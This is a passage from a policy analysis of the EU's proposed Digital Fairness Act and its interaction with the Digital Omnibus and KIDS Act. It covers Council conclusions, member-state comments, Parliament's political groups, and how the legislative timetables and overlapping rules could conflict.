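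EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, also criticised the Omnibus, concluding in November 2025 that it would streamline overlapping rules without reducing their overall burden. This assessment came about two weeks before the Commission's proposal, so it was based on the plans rather than the final text. EPICENTER and the Verfassungsblog article both doubt that the Omnibus lives up to its name, but they would fix it in opposite ways. EPICENTER objects that too much regulation would remain, while the article objects that people's rights would become smaller and less certain.

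*Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that by July industry found the deregulation drive too slow and digital rights groups thought it went too far. A reform can weaken privacy and still leave companies with most of their paperwork, so criticism from both sides doesn't show that the Commission found a sensible middle course.

*Digital Fairness Act and Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, is one of the few assessments to discuss both programmes together, though it was written before the Commission published the DFA. It credits the Omnibus with "genuine attempts at simplification" but reports that some observers expect new compliance problems, including differing interpretations of the revised GDPR. The DFA would introduce new terms for courts to interpret, so companies could face uncertainty about both sets of rules in the same few years.

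### What the Council asked for

People on both sides of the argument cite the member states, and both can draw on the Council of the EU's *Conclusions on the 2030 Consumer Agenda* (2026), a non-binding political statement that ministers approved on 26 February. In paragraph 6, the ministers recognise "existing regulatory gaps" and welcome the Commission's plan for a DFA. They also welcome its aim of simplifying rules for businesses, and want all measures to avoid "undue new bureaucracy".

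The better-known line on simplification is in paragraph 15, which DIGITALEUROPE and other business groups quoted in their March letter asking the Commission to pause the DFA. The letter, as DIGITALEUROPE published it, quotes the ministers as asking for new initiatives to be "aligned with the Union's overarching objective of simplification". An ellipsis in the quotation replaces the words "while maintaining a high level of consumer protection". The letter also omits the ministers' welcome for the DFA nine paragraphs earlier. Read in full, paragraph 15 supports writing the DFA carefully but not stopping it.

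The business groups could have made a better case from paragraph 14, in which the ministers ask the Commission to avoid overlaps, assess carefully whether new laws are needed, and check that authorities can enforce them. The unresolved overlap between the DFA and the DSA on deceptive design is hard to reconcile with that paragraph.

Paragraph 15 also leaves the main dispute open, because its objection is limited to "unnecessary" administrative burdens, particularly for small and medium-sized firms. A renewal reminder is a burden, but BEUC would consider it necessary, while a publisher that depends on subscribers forgetting to cancel would not.

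### Where governments differ

In January, twenty governments commented on a draft of the conclusions. Their remarks, in the Council of the EU's *Draft Council conclusions on the 2030 Consumer Agenda* (2026), are more revealing than the final compromise.

| Government | Request in January | Approved text in February |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | Say that simplification must not lower consumer protection | Included |
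| Czechia | Welcome a DFA only "if appropriate", after a review of existing law | No such condition |
| Luxembourg | Do not prejudge the impact assessment | Still welcomes the planned DFA |
| Ireland | Restore an earlier passage on the DFA | No call for a DFA, only a welcome |
| Denmark | Require well-documented benefits to consumers that outweigh the costs | Not included |
| France | Give the Commission powers to investigate and penalise widespread breaches | Mentions central powers as a possibility |
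| Finland | Stop naming video games as an example | Removed |

Poland did not fully agree with either side. It argued that the UCPD and newer digital laws could already address many of the problems, and that the Commission should thoroughly identify the gaps before proposing a DFA. But it also insisted on the protection clause, which the business groups' quotation omits.

Finland said that no industry should be singled out. Supercell, one of the largest mobile game makers, is based there, so Finnish negotiators may take a close interest in the rules on loot boxes and virtual currencies.

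Another likely dispute is over DFA measures that apply only to minors. In its comments, the Netherlands wrote that it did not favour such measures at that stage, that they can be hard to enforce, and that young adults and other consumers can also be vulnerable, for instance when playing games. The Commission has since proposed to ban paid loot boxes and pay-to-win features for minors only.

Luxembourg and France were cautious about new rules but supported enforcement. Luxembourg wanted existing single-market rules improved before the EU adopted new ones, but it also wanted stronger wording on the Commission's enforcement powers. France called the DFA a substantial contribution "but not the only solution" and asked for full implementation of existing digital law. Sweden was more reserved about central enforcement. It wanted to wait for an evaluation and noted that governments could strengthen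 their own authorities without new EU law.

Poland, Czechia and Luxembourg, the open doubters, would struggle to block the DFA. A blocking minority in the Council needs at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population, and these three have about 11%. Adding Germany, which was not among the twenty, would bring them to about 29%, so they would still need another fairly large country. They have a better chance of removing individual duties from the act.

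The comments are only a rough guide to how governments will negotiate. Officials wrote them about a non-binding text, nine months before there was a bill, and governments content with the draft had little reason to comment.

Governments' conduct on the Omnibus is more reliable evidence because they were negotiating actual law. Agence Europe's *Michael McGrath criticises EU27's lack of ambition on simplification* reports that on 16 June McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the DFA, pressed ministers to simplify more, telling them he was "concerned" about their changes to several omnibus packages, including those on personal data and cybersecurity. Four months later the Council agreed a position that kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which was consistent with ministers' earlier request for simplification that preserved protection.

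### Parliament and its political groups

The European Parliament has asked for this kind of law more than once. Its research service cites a resolution of 12 December 2023, passed by 545 votes to 12, in which MEPs called for legislation against addictive design, for the Commission to close gaps on dark patterns, and for attention-seeking features to be off by default. In a November 2025 resolution on protecting minors online, MEPs asked the Commission to use the Digital Fairness Act against addictive design, dark patterns and influencer marketing.

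These resolutions do not guarantee a majority for a stricter DFA. They are not binding, and voters elected a more right-wing Parliament in June 2024. Supporting a principle is also easier than supporting a clause that would require a local employer to redesign its app. Still, the off switch in Article 17 is weaker than what Parliament requested in 2023, so MEPs who want to strengthen it can say they are holding the Commission to that request.

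Stroebele Romero reports that, after publication, the German MEP Katarina Barley of the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D) said that addictive features should be off by default and that companies should not shift responsibility to users. Two days earlier, Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens, who fears another cookie banner, had warned of a "historic mistake".

In October, the Socialists and Democrats called for a ban on dynamic and personalised pricing in transport, live entertainment, culture and sport. The Commission would only require ticket sellers to show the current and highest price in a virtual queue. A ban would stop concert prices from rising while fans wait. It could backfire in transport, where airlines and railways have long charged less for early bookings than for late ones. With a single price for everyone, people who book months ahead would probably pay more.

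The liberal group Renew Europe welcomed the DFA on 11 November and promised to keep it "simple and enforceable". Svenja Hahn, its coordinator on the consumer protection committee, called the existing digital rules overly complex and sometimes contradictory. She wants the DFA to remove overlaps, particularly on dark patterns. MEPs can check for overlaps article by article, which makes her demand more useful than a general call for less red tape.

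At the committee meeting on 9 November, Christel Schaldemose (S&D) said that most people can be deceived online and that everyone is at risk. Jeannette Baljeu (Renew) made a similar point. If many Renew members agree, the Commission's practice of reserving the strictest rules for minors could be harder to defend than the business groups hope.

Even so, S&D, Renew, the Greens and The Left together hold only about 310 of Parliament's 720 seats. A stricter DFA would therefore normally need votes from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group. The EPP can also form majorities with groups to its right, as it did in November 2025 to pass Parliament's position on a sustainability omnibus. It could do the same on the Digital Omnibus and then negotiate the DFA with the centre and left. Different majorities would then write the two laws, and neither would have much reason to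 make its law fit the other's.

### How the timetables interact

Legislators will be working on the DFA, the KIDS Act and the data part of the Omnibus at the same time. Parliament's position on the data part is due in early 2027. The Commission plans to finish its Digital Fitness Check in the first quarter of 2027, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*. Lithuania will take over the Council presidency and the unfinished files from Ireland in January.

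Business groups wanted the DFA to wait for that review. BEUC's *Memorandum Irish Presidency* (2026) makes nearly the same argument against the Omnibus, that the EU should concentrate on implementing and enforcing its current rules. The Commission has accepted neither request. If the review leads to proposals to change the DSA, DFA negotiators may have to adjust cross-references to a law that is still changing.

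The order in which the laws pass could matter as much as their content.

| Subject | If the other law passes first | If the DFA or simplification directive passes first |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data (Omnibus) | DFA negotiators know which definition they are using and can write their own | A later change could narrow the DFA's bans without anyone amending it |
| Age checks (KIDS Act) | Games companies can use them to apply the loot box ban | Companies may have to rely on the age a player gives |
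| Addictive features (KIDS Act) | DFA negotiators can copy its definitions | The KIDS Act could use different ones |
| ePrivacy Directive (Omnibus) | The simplification directive must fit the amended version | The Omnibus must fit the amended version |

The Omnibus is about a year ahead of the DFA, so its negotiators will probably finish first, which is the safer order for personal data. The KIDS Act is only two months ahead and could easily fall behind, since compulsory age checks are themselves controversial.

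Amendments could also undo a compromise in another file. Suppose the final Omnibus makes it easier for companies to train AI on customers' messages without consent. MEPs who opposed this change could propose a ban in the DFA on using such systems to personalise offers. The GDPR would then let a company build a tool that consumer law would not let it use. There may be good reasons for such a ban, but it would reduce the saving that the Commission had promised from the Omnibus.

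Duplication is a more likely problem for the KIDS Act. If Parliament changed Article 17 of the DFA so that addictive features were off by default for everyone, autoplay for a 15-year-old would come under two rules. The KIDS Act would forbid it, while the DFA would appear to let the teenager turn it back on. A video app could comply with both by following the ban, but its designers would need legal advice to know this. One sentence excluding minors from that part of Article 17 would solve the problem.

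The lists of addictive features in the DFA and the KIDS Act could also diverge, because the Commission could add a feature to the DFA's list by delegated act. Unless the KIDS Act uses the same list, adults might be able to turn off a feature that companies could still use on children.

Negotiators can prevent conflicts between laws with ordinary provisions that state which law prevails or make one law apply only once another is in force. But someone has to notice the conflict first, and each proposal has its own negotiators, who make many of their concessions late and under pressure.

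A later omnibus could also reopen the DFA. The Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act 15 months after that law entered into force. If legislators adopted the DFA in 2028 and kept the 12-month deadline, its duties would start in 2029, when the next European elections will be held and a new Commission will probably take office. Domínguez de Olazábal already expects annoyance with off switches to lead to demands for simplification. A new Commission looking for rules to cut could find the DFA an easy candidate.
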